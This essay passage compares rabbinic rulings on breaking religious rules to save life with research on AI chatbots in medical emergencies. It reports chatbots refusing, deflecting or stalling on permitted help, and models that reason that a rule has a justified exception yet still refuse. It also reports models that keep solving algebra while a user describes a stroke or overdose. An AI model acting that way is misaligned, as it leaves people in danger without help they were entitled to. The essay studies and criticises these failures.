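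Tzohar's advice is closer to the Act than to Radbaz. Cherlow and colleagues say that a patient must accept necessary treatment and that persuading him is a great commandment. They oppose force if his life is not in danger or if he has reasonable grounds for refusing. Where they think Jewish law permits force, they note that Israeli law forbids it unless the Act's conditions are met. They do not rule separately on religious scruples, which *General Rules Regarding the Treatment of Patients* would still override.

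### What observant patients do

There is little evidence about how often patients endanger themselves for religious reasons. *A single day fasting may increase emergency room visits*, a paper on kidney-stone pain, notes that nobody has reported the exact rate of fasting on Yom Kippur. Polls suggest that 50 to 70 percent of Jews fast, including nearly all ultra-Orthodox Jews. Ynetnews says that many believers fast against medical advice until their condition worsens, but gives no figures.

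The medical studies mostly concern patients who took precautions. In *Type 1 diabetes and prolonged fasting*, Reiter, Wexler and colleagues followed 56 people who intended to fast for more than 25 hours. The researchers taught them how to adjust their insulin, check their blood sugar often and recognize when to stop. Thirty-seven completed the fast. This suggests that some people with type 1 diabetes can fast under supervision, but about a third of those who try will have to stop. The study does not show what happens to people who ignore their doctors.

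Becker, Karpati and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of the Yom Kippur fast on emergency room visits*, searched an Israeli medical database for 1999 to 2009 and found no apparent increase in emergency visits by people with diabetes in the 48 hours after the fast began. The result is reassuring about diabetic patients as a group, but many of them may have eaten, and patients reluctant to travel on a holy day may not have gone to a hospital.

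The closest study concerns porphyria, a group of rare inherited disorders in which fasting can trigger attacks. Edel, Mamet and colleagues surveyed Israeli patients and reviewed what had happened to them in *A 25-Hour Fast Among Quiescent Hereditary Coproporphyria and Variegate Porphyria Patients*. Of 61 patients with hereditary coproporphyria or variegate porphyria, 30 fasted every year, according to Porphyria News' *Fasting for a day doesn't worsen porphyria symptoms*. Only one of the 30 reported symptoms. They were mild, and he kept fasting in later years. But all 30 had gone at least two years without an attack before they began to fast. Of 24 patients with another type, 21 did not fast. Most of these patients seem to have judged their risk sensibly.

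Studies of Ramadan, when Muslims fast from dawn to sunset for a month, give more evidence about patients who disregard medical advice. *Safety of high-risk diabetic patients during Ramadan at a tertiary care hospital* reports that 40 percent of such patients at one Pakistani hospital did not follow the advice they were given. *Ramadan fasting practices and acute complications among Arab children* describes a survey of 242 young people with diabetes. Doctors had allowed only 110 of them to fast, yet the median participant fasted for 22 days. Fifteen developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and six had severe low blood sugar. These figures come from a different religion and a much longer fast, so they cannot be used to give a rate for Yom Kippur.

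No published study seems to have measured how often observant Jews delay seeking medical care on the Sabbath. The rabbis' concern about such delays rests on cases and on reasoning about what people are likely to do.

### A diabetic patient who insists on fasting

In *Yom Kippur Fast*, a question on an ask-the-rabbi website, a 53-year-old man who injects insulin says he has had five heart attacks, the latest on a minor fast day six months earlier. He asked before Yom Kippur. A harder case would be a competent 40-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes who has decided to fast whatever anyone tells her.

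She should see her doctor some weeks before the fast, as *Diabetic patients in the Yom Kippur fast*, a review for physicians, advises every diabetic patient who intends to fast. If her blood sugar is stable, the doctor may let her try fasting with a plan like the one Reiter and colleagues used. If she agrees to eat when the plan requires it, there is no refusal to override.

Suppose instead that she has recently had several severe lows and the doctor says that fasting could kill her. Jewish law follows the doctor even if she is sure she can manage. Someone should find out why she is refusing. If she distrusts this doctor, another specialist may help. If she is afraid of sinning, a rabbi can tell her what Bornstein told his son-in-law. Bornstein's letter also offers a compromise, eating less than half an egg's bulk in any eight minutes, if the doctor thinks that is enough. It will not be enough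 if her blood sugar is falling quickly.

If she still refuses, she will begin Yom Kippur alert and feeling well. Radbaz's ruling would let her family feed her by force, but Feinstein's would not let them hold her down. An Israeli ethics committee would find it hard to approve force at this point, because she does not yet need urgent treatment. Her family can stay with her, check her blood sugar if she lets them, and keep sugar and an emergency injection ready.

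By afternoon she may be sweating and confused. Low blood sugar impairs judgment, so her refusal now counts for less, and under Jewish law the family should give her sugar at once. If she is unconscious, they should use the injection, since she could choke on food. Under section 15(3) of the *Patient's Rights Act*, a clinician may also give urgent treatment when a patient's condition makes it impossible to get her consent. That clause does not mention earlier objections, whereas the clause on non-urgent treatment excludes patients who are known to object.

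Waiting until she is confused is risky, and someone who favors force could reasonably say the family should have acted in the morning. But if they hold her down this year, she may fast alone and in secret next year. The rabbis who let ambulance volunteers drive home were worried about the same kind of effect on a later emergency.

She is also likely to consent afterward, because she wants to live and would give up only part of one day's fast. Auerbach's patient, who also had diabetes, would have had to live without legs.

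## AI systems that refuse, deflect or stall when a user may be dying

People who are unsure whether an illness is dangerous can now ask a chatbot before they call a doctor. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people were using it every day. Some of them may be diabetic patients who have become confused during a fast, or their relatives. A chatbot cannot give a patient sugar, so it can help only by telling someone what to do while there is still time.

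### How safety training leads to over-refusal

Over-refusal usually happens when a legitimate request resembles a harmful one. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to write from a huge collection of text. At that stage it will answer almost anything. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, largely by showing it examples and rewarding refusals.

The model learns from those examples rather than from a definition of harm, so it may learn to recognize words common in dangerous requests instead of what makes the requests dangerous. Someone who asks how many of a certain pill would be fatal may be planning suicide, or may have a toddler who has just swallowed the pills. If the training examples include many cases of the first kind and few of the second, the model may refuse both. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez et al., 2026) cites research from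 2024 showing that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests.

In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a test that includes harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses that question is reacting to the word "kill". The test made over-refusal measurable, and researchers still use it, but it was not designed to show what happens to a user in an emergency.

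### Six ways to fail a man with asthma

Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma tells a chatbot that he is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) included such a patient, and the study's physicians judged that he should go to an emergency department at once. A chatbot could fail him in several ways.

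| Failure | What the chatbot does | Is it a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | Says it cannot discuss medical problems | Yes |
| Referral with no usable instruction | Tells him to consult a professional, but not whom, how or how soon | Only on a broad definition |
| Needless clarifying question | Asks when his asthma began before giving any advice | No |
| Slow reasoning | Gives the right advice after a long pause | No |
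| Carrying on with another task | Finishes the homework he also asked about and ignores his breathing | No |
| Under-triage | Tells him to see a doctor in the next day or two | No |

Researchers define refusal differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts any reply that does not engage with the request as the situation requires, including one that steers the user to another topic. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge in nine languages, counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and offers nothing of substance. The vague referral in the table would be a refusal under the first definition but perhaps not under the second, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

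The failures also need different remedies. Training a model to refuse less may help with outright refusals, but it will not make the model reason faster. It will not correct under-triage either, because a chatbot that tells this man to wait until tomorrow is underestimating the danger rather than being too cautious.

### Explicit refusals are rare

Chatbots rarely refuse medical questions outright, so refusal seems unlikely to be the main problem. *HealMed* collected 3,600 answers to open-ended medical questions from each of four commercial models, 400 in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 16 times (0.44 percent). The newer GPT-5.4 refused twice (0.06 percent), OpenAI's o4-mini once, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never.

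None of the four models refused a question in English. Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, and it refused 2 percent of the time in Zulu. A low average refusal rate can therefore hide worse service for people who write in languages with less training text.

The questions in *HealMed* came from existing collections and did not describe people in an emergency. The strict definition of refusal also leaves out evasive replies that contain a little information. Even at its low refusal rate, GPT-5.4 would refuse about 22,000 questions a day if 40 million people each asked it one, though few of those questions would concern a life in danger.

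*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,680 trials, about a quarter of them emergencies. Timeouts and other technical faults left 26 results missing at first, and the researchers found no sign that a safety policy had blocked any of them. However, the researchers told the chatbots that the task was triage (sorting patients by urgency), which may have made refusals less likely than in an ordinary conversation.

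Together, these results are good evidence that current models seldom refuse medical questions outright. They do not show how often a model's reply is polite and accurate but doesn't help someone who cannot breathe.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Some refusals are correct even when the user is in danger. A chatbot should not describe a method of suicide to someone who wants to use it, but that person still needs help, perhaps urgently.

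Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had met a refusal, under the researchers' broad definition. That figure is not a rate per conversation, and the survey dates from August 2025, so it predates many models now in use.

The participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to neutral. Individual ratings varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Participants rated the effect in the first few hours (3.49) lower than the effect over days or longer (4.07). The first few hours matter most in an emergency, so the lower figure is more relevant. However, the examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences,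 which may have lowered all the ratings.

The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They concluded that the effect of a refusal depends on what the user expected, how the chatbot words it, what help it points to and what happens next. Participants wanted referrals suited to the user's situation and support that continued after the refusal.

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to build such refusals in *PSYCHOSAFE*. They instructed Qwen 3.5 27B, a model that anyone can download, to decline warmly, suggest a calming or self-help step, name a suitable service and close with encouragement. On 500 prompts about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes, the average score rose from 72 to 92 out of 100.

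Another AI model did the scoring and agreed moderately well with two human raters. But it gave credit for naming a service, which the instructions had required, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Nobody in distress took part, and the score does not measure whether anyone would have called the service.

The researchers also trained the model directly on such refusals. It then refused and referred almost every time, but its replies were less relevant to what the person had written. In tests that included XSTest, what it had learned carried over poorly to other kinds of request. The researchers want more varied training examples, so that models offer this kind of help selectively. Otherwise a model may send the parent of the toddler with the pills to a suicide helpline instead of poison control.

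### Banners that appear for the wrong people

A chatbot can also refer people to help through a separate banner. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* explains that the user then sees a banner with ways to reach a person, including helplines for the user's country. Local helplines make the referral easier to act on, since an American number does not help someone in London.

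ChatGPT Health has a similar banner, which links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 written cases of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for only four of the 14. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although a specific method usually means greater danger.

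One of the patients was a 27-year-old man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history. It never appeared when the message also included normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make someone less likely to take an overdose.

In both sets of versions, the chatbot advised the man in its written answer to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. It had therefore neither refused nor misjudged the urgency, but the man lacked a number he could call that night.

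### Algebra during a stroke

Lanzeray and colleagues studied the opposite of over-refusal, in which a model keeps helping with something that no longer matters. They combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation to make 150 scenarios at five levels of urgency. At the lowest level, the user is in a noisy airport. At the fourth, one user has a numb face and smells burnt toast, and another has taken 12 tablets of a painkiller and sleep aid. At the highest, a king cobra has bitten the user, or a parachute has failed to open. In every message, the user then changes the subject with "anyway" and asks for help with the algebra assignment.

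The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5 mini and nano, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama declined to do the algebra in nearly 80 percent of the most urgent cases, usually telling the user to call for help. Gemini also declined more often as the danger grew. By contrast, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 nano, which are reasoning models that work through a problem step by step before answering, completed the task more than 95 percent of the time. When one user mentioned the smell of burnt toast, Qwen began its reply with the polynomial.

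The 95 percent figure shows how often the models finished the homework, so it can't tell us how many users received no warning. The researchers counted a task as complete if the reply contained a final answer in the box that mathematical models normally draw around it. A reply that first tells the user to call 911 and then solves the equation counts the same as one that never mentions the danger. Claude and Gemini often gave the warning and then the solution. Lanzeray and colleagues criticize such replies for sending mixed signals, but a user who reads the warning first can stop reading and call.

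The reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, even in the most urgent cases. The American Heart Association estimates that a cardiac arrest victim's chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent a minute, so if a bystander waited 15 seconds for an answer, the victim's remaining chance would fall by about 2 to 3 percent. Delaying the instruction to call an ambulance and start CPR would therefore do real harm, but much less than leaving it out.

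Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train models for mathematics. A model is rewarded for each correct solution but hardly ever for leaving a solvable problem alone. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they have only a correlation. GPT-4.1 nano also ignored the emergencies, although OpenAI does not market it as a reasoning model, so training for long reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Telling the models to put the user's safety first made Llama and Gemini decline more often but had little effect on the strongest reasoning models.

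All eight models tested were small or older ones when the study appeared in January 2026, and none was its developer's best. By the end of the year they were several generations behind the leading systems. The results show that a model can do algebra well and still overlook a dying user, but they are poor evidence of how often the best current models would do so. The scenarios are also artificial, since few people would ask for algebra help during a free fall, though someone with early stroke symptoms may well try to finish an assignment.

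### Emergencies that a chatbot rates as less urgent

There is more evidence of under-triage than of any of the other failures, and the best-known figure comes from a study of ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 answers. Three physicians had rated the urgency of each case in advance on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

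In 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But those 64 answers concerned only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in 128 other answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The study therefore found a serious weakness in recognizing emergencies that develop gradually, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

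The explanations for the asthma answers are troubling. In one, the model mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The same explanation pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences.

Reassurance from other people also affected recommendations in borderline cases. When the message said that friends or relatives thought the symptoms were minor, the recommendation changed 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it didn't mention this. Most of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable, but an anxious patient's family may easily offer this kind of reassurance.

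#### The effect of the answer format

The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters without asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. When the models had to answer the reworded cases with a single letter, it was 21 percent.

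The 50 percent is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers advised same-day care. The four-step scale had no same-day level, so the scorers put these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours". Same-day care is much better than an appointment two days later, but it may still be too slow for a man whose inhaler has stopped working.

In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An under-triage rate from one format therefore cannot represent how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use.

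In 60 percent of the free answers to the emergency cases, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report. Such a condition can be useful if the patient can check it immediately. For example, telling a man to call an ambulance if he cannot finish a sentence hardly delays him. A chatbot that gives no advice until he replies is more like the bystander who leaves to find a rabbi. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not count these two kinds of answer separately, so their figure does not measure how often models ask needless questions.

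#### Missed emergencies and unnecessary trips

A model may under-triage because it does not detect the danger, or because it detects it but gives too much weight to avoiding an unnecessary hospital visit. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

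Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in danger, and suppose that missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Sending the patient to hospital is better when *p* × *R* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(*R* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the patient should go only if the probability is above 50 percent. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17 percent, and if it is ten times as bad, to about 9 percent. A patient with a 30 percent chance of being in danger would stay at home under the first threshold and go to hospital under the other two.

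The models distinguished emergencies from other cases well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random other case 95 to 99 percent of the time. On the cases from the original study, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 referred 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies to hospital without special instructions, along with 12 to 28 percent of the patients who did not need to go. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies, with about 10 percent unnecessary referrals.

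The researchers then told GPT-5 mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip. It caught about 50% more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A sentence or two of instructions may therefore prevent many missed emergencies. The researchers could not test the original ChatGPT Health, which is no longer available. It had missed more emergencies than GPT-5 mini's probabilities would predict, so its weighting of the two errors is probably only part of the explanation.

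#### Other emergencies

Chatbots did better with psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 (5.5 percent), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In these cases, the chatbots often described a severe decline but played it down because the person had no active suicide plan or was not violent. Whenever they stated their confidence in these wrong answers, it was high, so a user would have had no warning.

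Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97 percent) treated the case as more urgent than it was. Overstating urgency is safer than understating it, but people may stop listening to a chatbot that keeps telling them to go to hospital. The test was in one respect easier than real life, because each message contained every fact needed for the decision and ran to about 560 words, far more than most people in a crisis would write.

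Breathing problems remained difficult for newer systems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to three chatbots through their ordinary websites in July 2026. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. These are only 4, 8 and 11 questions, so the percentages are imprecise. However, the chatbots were free to answer in their own words, and some patients would still have waited too long.

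All these studies used written cases, and none tracked what patients actually did. Current chatbots usually recognize an obvious emergency but can miss one that depends on how an illness is developing, and the risk varies a good deal between systems. This is a narrower conclusion than some of the headlines drew.

### What the developers require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lets a company that builds a product on Claude restrict the subjects it discusses. Regardless of the company's instructions, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if it can go no further. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes the broader goal of preventing its models from causing serious harm to users or others, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats. The February 2025 edition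 also had a more direct rule, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that ChatGPT offers local crisis resources to users at risk of self-harm and, in the most serious cases, directs people to emergency help.

Anthropic's document also addresses over-refusal, saying that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and listing faults such as refusing because of very unlikely harms and answering medical questions badly out of excessive caution. Its minimum for emergencies is modest. A furniture shop's customer-service chatbot would meet it by telling a customer with chest pain to call an ambulance, and would not have to explain what to do until the ambulance came. The replies in *MortalMATH* that gave a warning and then solved the equation would also meet it.

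Rules of this kind work best against outright refusal and against companies that restrict a chatbot too tightly. They are less effective against under-triage, because the model has to recognize that a life is at risk before the rules apply. ChatGPT Health, for example, told the man with asthma to see a doctor but was wrong about how soon he needed to go.

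## How far the rabbinic judgments apply to AI refusals

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between the Jewish law of saving life and AI systems that refuse or stall, so the case for one has to be argued from the older sources. The nearest discussions are about other questions. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot*, an article from the winter of 2025–26, is about whether a Jew may ask a chatbot about Jewish law and rely on its reasoning.

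The same article describes a responsum on AI that the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox denomination, adopted about six years earlier. It starts from a Talmudic discussion of courtyards. Jewish law normally blames a person who commits an offence on someone else's orders, because he could have refused. But if a man keeps a stolen goat in his courtyard, it would be absurd to punish the courtyard, which can't refuse and has neither duties nor free will. Scribe Quarterly explains that, by the same reasoning, the person who appointed an AI system to act remains liable for what it does.

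If this is right, a chatbot cannot be guilty of bloodshed, whatever it tells a dying person. The charge would instead apply to the people who trained or deployed it.

### Who is asking and who is asked

A model that stalls is closest to the one who asks (*sho'el*). The user has already described a possible danger to life, but the model withholds the one instruction that matters while it asks about his medical history or, as Lanzeray and colleagues found, works through his algebra. A referral can be worse than a delay. If a user is ready to act, a chatbot that tells him to consult an authority first turns him into the one who asks.

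The developer is then the one who is asked (*nish'al*). A model's response in an emergency depends on decisions its developer made during training, often months before. Without a clear instruction about emergencies, the model falls back on general caution, much like a congregation whose rabbi never taught the exception. The developer is in a harder position than the rabbi, because people could still consult the rabbi during the emergency. The original wording of the 1289 manuscript, in which the one who is asked must be ready, describes the developer's duty fairly well.

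The match is not exact, because users also ask chatbots questions. When someone asks whether he may call an ambulance, the chatbot is in the rabbi's position and should, as Guggenheimer expected of the rabbi, cut the question short and send him to help.

The pious fool resembles an AI system that refuses so that it won't be faulted for a harmful answer. Developers test how often their models give harmful answers, and a refusal seldom counts as one, even if the person asking would have collapsed a minute later. Similarly, the man who stopped to take off his tefillin protected them from the water but delayed the rescue. Rules against giving medical advice or looking at an undressed woman are sensible in many situations, but they stop applying when someone is dying.

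The comparison fits a developer who sincerely believes that refusing is safe. A company that knows its disclaimers leave people without help, but keeps them to avoid lawsuits, is closer to the cunning scoundrel on Rabbi Joshua's list.

### An ambulance on the Sabbath

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot on Saturday morning that his 68-year-old father has had heavy chest pain for ten minutes. He asks whether he may call an ambulance on the Sabbath.

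The chatbot could tell the son to consult his rabbi, which is a reasonable default for most religious questions. In an opinion piece for the Jewish newspaper J., Danielle Sobkin describes asking a woman whether she had checked an AI system's answer with a rabbi. The woman said that the AI answer was "good enough", and Sobkin worries that people will stop asking one another. Her worry makes sense for a question such as whether a pot is kosher, which can wait until Sunday, but the father needs help immediately. Many rabbis do not answer the telephone on the Sabbath, so the son would probably have to walk to the synagogue, where the rabbi would tell him to call an ambulance. The chatbot's respectful suggestion would therefore make him delay help in order to ask a rabbi, which the Jerusalem Talmud calls bloodshed.

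If the chatbot says only that it cannot give medical or religious advice and that he should seek professional help, it at least does not send him out of the house. He might take "seek professional help" as permission to call. But since he was scrupulous enough to ask, he may instead conclude that the question is difficult.

The third possible answer is "Call now; Jewish law requires it." Anyone whose father is in this condition should be told to call. The rest of the answer addresses the son's reason for hesitating, and it is accurate, because Karo's code makes it a commandment to break the Sabbath for a dangerous illness. The instruction comes first so that the son can act after reading two words. Once he has called, the chatbot can tell him to unlock the door, stay with his father and send someone for a defibrillator.

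A chatbot might also tell a devout man that many rabbis permit the call and that the decision is his. This presents a duty as an option, and he may then decide not to call because that looks like the stricter observance.

Models do give answers of this kind. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one, and scored whether the advice agreed with the user's tradition. In one dilemma, a Muslim employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer. A model correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation, then told him that "only you can decide" whether to put it off.

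The models scored higher when the user's faith was stated. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average across three traditions, including Judaism, was 0.10 when the user did not name his faith, 0.55 when one line identified him as practicing, and 0.84 when the model also had a one-page guide to the tradition. A man who asks about the Sabbath has more or less named his faith already. But AI judges assigned the scores, and the averages cover many kinds of dilemma, so they do not predict what a model would tell him.

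*FaithfulBench* also suggests when a referral is appropriate. In a Catholic case about a man dying of cancer, a reply that only states the Church's ban on euthanasia and says to ask a priest can score no higher than zero. The Protestant guide sends users to their own church for questions on which Protestants disagree. A similar rule would work for the son. Rabbis agree about calling the ambulance, so the chatbot should answer that question itself. It can refer him to a rabbi about traveling home from the hospital, since opinions differ on that and he will have time to ask by then.

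### Seeing the exception and refusing anyway

The son's question, unlike those in most tests of over-refusal, is about an act that ordinarily breaks a rule. Killing a computer process, the example from XSTest, only sounds harmful. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests in which the user wants to break a rule and has a good reason.

The study used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting around the rules of governments, employers, landlords, schools and other authorities, including 77 about faith groups. In some requests, which served as controls, the rule was fair and an AI model ought to refuse. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the rule was sound but the user's situation justified an exception.

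The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families. When the user had a good reason to break the rule, the models gave usable help only 24.6 percent of the time. Otherwise they refused outright or offered sympathy and alternatives that did not meet the request. The risk of spreading dangerous knowledge explains only part of this, because the models refused 59.6 percent of the requests that required no such knowledge.

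The AI judge found that in 56.5 percent of these refusals, the model had reasoned about why the rule might not deserve obedience but still refused. Human reviewers thought the judge credited models with such reasoning too readily, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, these refusals resemble the case of the bystander who knows the rule about danger to life but still goes to find the rabbi.

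Models helped least often when a sound rule had a justified exception (22.7 percent, compared with 32.9 percent when an illegitimate authority had made the rule). The Sabbath question belongs in this group because the son does not object to the Sabbath itself. However, the group is unevenly defined. One of its examples is a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, which few people would excuse, although a later check should have removed weak cases.

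The study also scores the models a little harshly, because it counts advice to appeal or see a lawyer as a failure to help, and sometimes an appeal is the wiser course. None of the results comes from a test of medical emergencies, and developers have since released newer models. The most important difference is that the son is not trying to evade Jewish law, which requires him to call, so a model that treats his question as a request to get around a religious rule has misunderstood the rule.

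Making models more willing to break rules would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the justified requests, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests to evade fair rules. The GPT-5.4 models never helped with more than 10.8 percent of the justified requests, and extra reasoning made almost no difference to the full-size model. A model has to tell good reasons from bad ones, as the rabbis did when they distinguished zealous rescuers from reckless ones, rather than be generally permissive like Grok or generally cautious like GPT-5.4.

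### Harm to other people

Lighting a stove on the Sabbath injures nobody, but a chatbot's answer can injure people outside the conversation. A man who says his brother has swallowed poison may be planning to poison him, and he would have reason to ask about the fatal dose in either case.

In Jewish law, a rescuer may break a stranger's jars to save a life but may not commit murder to do so. The comparison therefore gives a developer good grounds for withholding information that is likely to get someone killed, but not for withholding everything that sounds similar.

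*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, draws a similar distinction between questions about drugs. It says that explaining how to test a substance for fentanyl protects the user, while explaining how to manufacture methamphetamine does not. It considers a blanket refusal to answer questions about drug interactions an "abdication" rather than a form of safety.

Most emergency advice is easy to classify because it is of no use to someone lying about an emergency. The chatbot can tell the man to call an ambulance or poison control and to keep the container, and he does not need to know the fatal dose to do any of that.

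### Only the user's word

Unlike a rescuer, who can usually see the child in the water, a chatbot has only the user's message, which may be false. The user could be joking, testing the chatbot or inventing an emergency to get an answer it would otherwise refuse to give.

Jewish law does not insist on seeing the danger, though, as the diggers at the collapsed wall and the Hatzalah dispatchers show.

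A deliberate lie is a harder problem, because the liar can shape his story to get the answer he wants. The risk depends on what he could do with that answer. Someone who invents a father with chest pain learns that people with chest pain should call an ambulance. Even if only one such message in a hundred were true, answering all of them would do little harm, apart from any false ambulance calls that followed.

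The calculation changes if the information is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people ask for details of a poison, saying they need them to save a relative. Of these, 999 are honest, and the details would save one life for every hundred of them, but the remaining user is lying and will kill a hundred people. Answering everyone would save about ten lives and lead to a hundred deaths. The chatbot should withhold the details and tell every user how to reach emergency help.

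A chatbot that relies on the user's word can also miss a real danger. The son might write that his father has "some discomfort" when the father is gray and sweating. The chatbot is then in the position of the man with the nuts outside the locked door, and it should assume the worse case, as the rabbis did.

### When the advice itself could kill

Bad medical instructions can make things worse, which opening a door rarely does. Joseph Karo addressed this risk in his code. He wrote that a physician who withholds treatment is guilty of bloodshed, and in the same paragraph he also applied this judgment to anyone who practices medicine without expertise, or when someone more expert is present (Yoreh De'ah 336:1).

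For the son, the more expert person is the ambulance dispatcher, who can question him and direct him until the crew arrives. If the chatbot tells him to call now, he can reach the dispatcher within seconds. The chatbot takes a bigger risk if it also chooses a drug, because aspirin often helps in a heart attack but can harm someone whose aorta is tearing, and both conditions cause chest pain. It can leave that decision to the dispatcher.

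Advice to call for help is rarely dangerous, so fear of giving wrong instructions is a poor reason to withhold it. But some of what people think of as first aid can be dangerous, such as giving sugar to a diabetic who may be unconscious. Shneur Zalman limited Sabbath treatment to remedies that are well known or recommended by an expert, and the same limit would be sensible for a chatbot.

The case for answering is stronger when nobody more expert is within reach. If a bleeding hiker can message a chatbot but cannot get through to emergency services, the chatbot should give him what guidance it can on stopping the bleeding and indicate which parts are uncertain.

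### One answer for millions of people

A bystander decides about one person, but a model gives much the same answer to everyone who describes the same symptoms, so a mistake that would be forgivable in a bystander can injure thousands of people. Many unnecessary ambulance calls would also leave fewer crews for patients who need them.

Suppose a million people a year describe a certain kind of chest pain to a chatbot, and 2 percent of them are having an emergency. If calling emergency services immediately saves one in twenty of those 20,000, telling everyone to call saves 1,000 lives. Suppose also that every 10,000 unnecessary calls delay the crews enough to kill one other patient. The 980,000 unnecessary calls would cause 98 deaths, so the advice is still clearly right.

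If the symptom is so vague that only one person in 10,000 is having an emergency, the same advice saves five lives and loses about a hundred. The number of users therefore matters, but that does not mean a chatbot should be cautious about every emergency. Abraham's remark that a remote possibility does not count as danger to life applies here. A healthy teenager with a brief twinge needs a different answer from a 68-year-old man with ten minutes of heavy pain.

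Stalling by a chatbot is also a policy, because it is repeated across many users. If 100,000 people with an emergency used a chatbot in a year, and needless questions lowered their chance of survival by an average of one percentage point, 1,000 more of them would die. Whoever made the chatbot ask those questions may have thought each one was harmless.

The rabbis were used to thinking about policies. Segal worried about what onlookers in one room would learn from the lighting of a stove. A chatbot that tells every Sabbath user to ask a rabbi would teach hesitation to far more people.

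The size of that audience is a strong argument for careful testing before release, when the developer can consult doctors and rabbis and measure the model's errors. A user in an emergency needs an answer that somebody has already checked.

### Agents that do not stop

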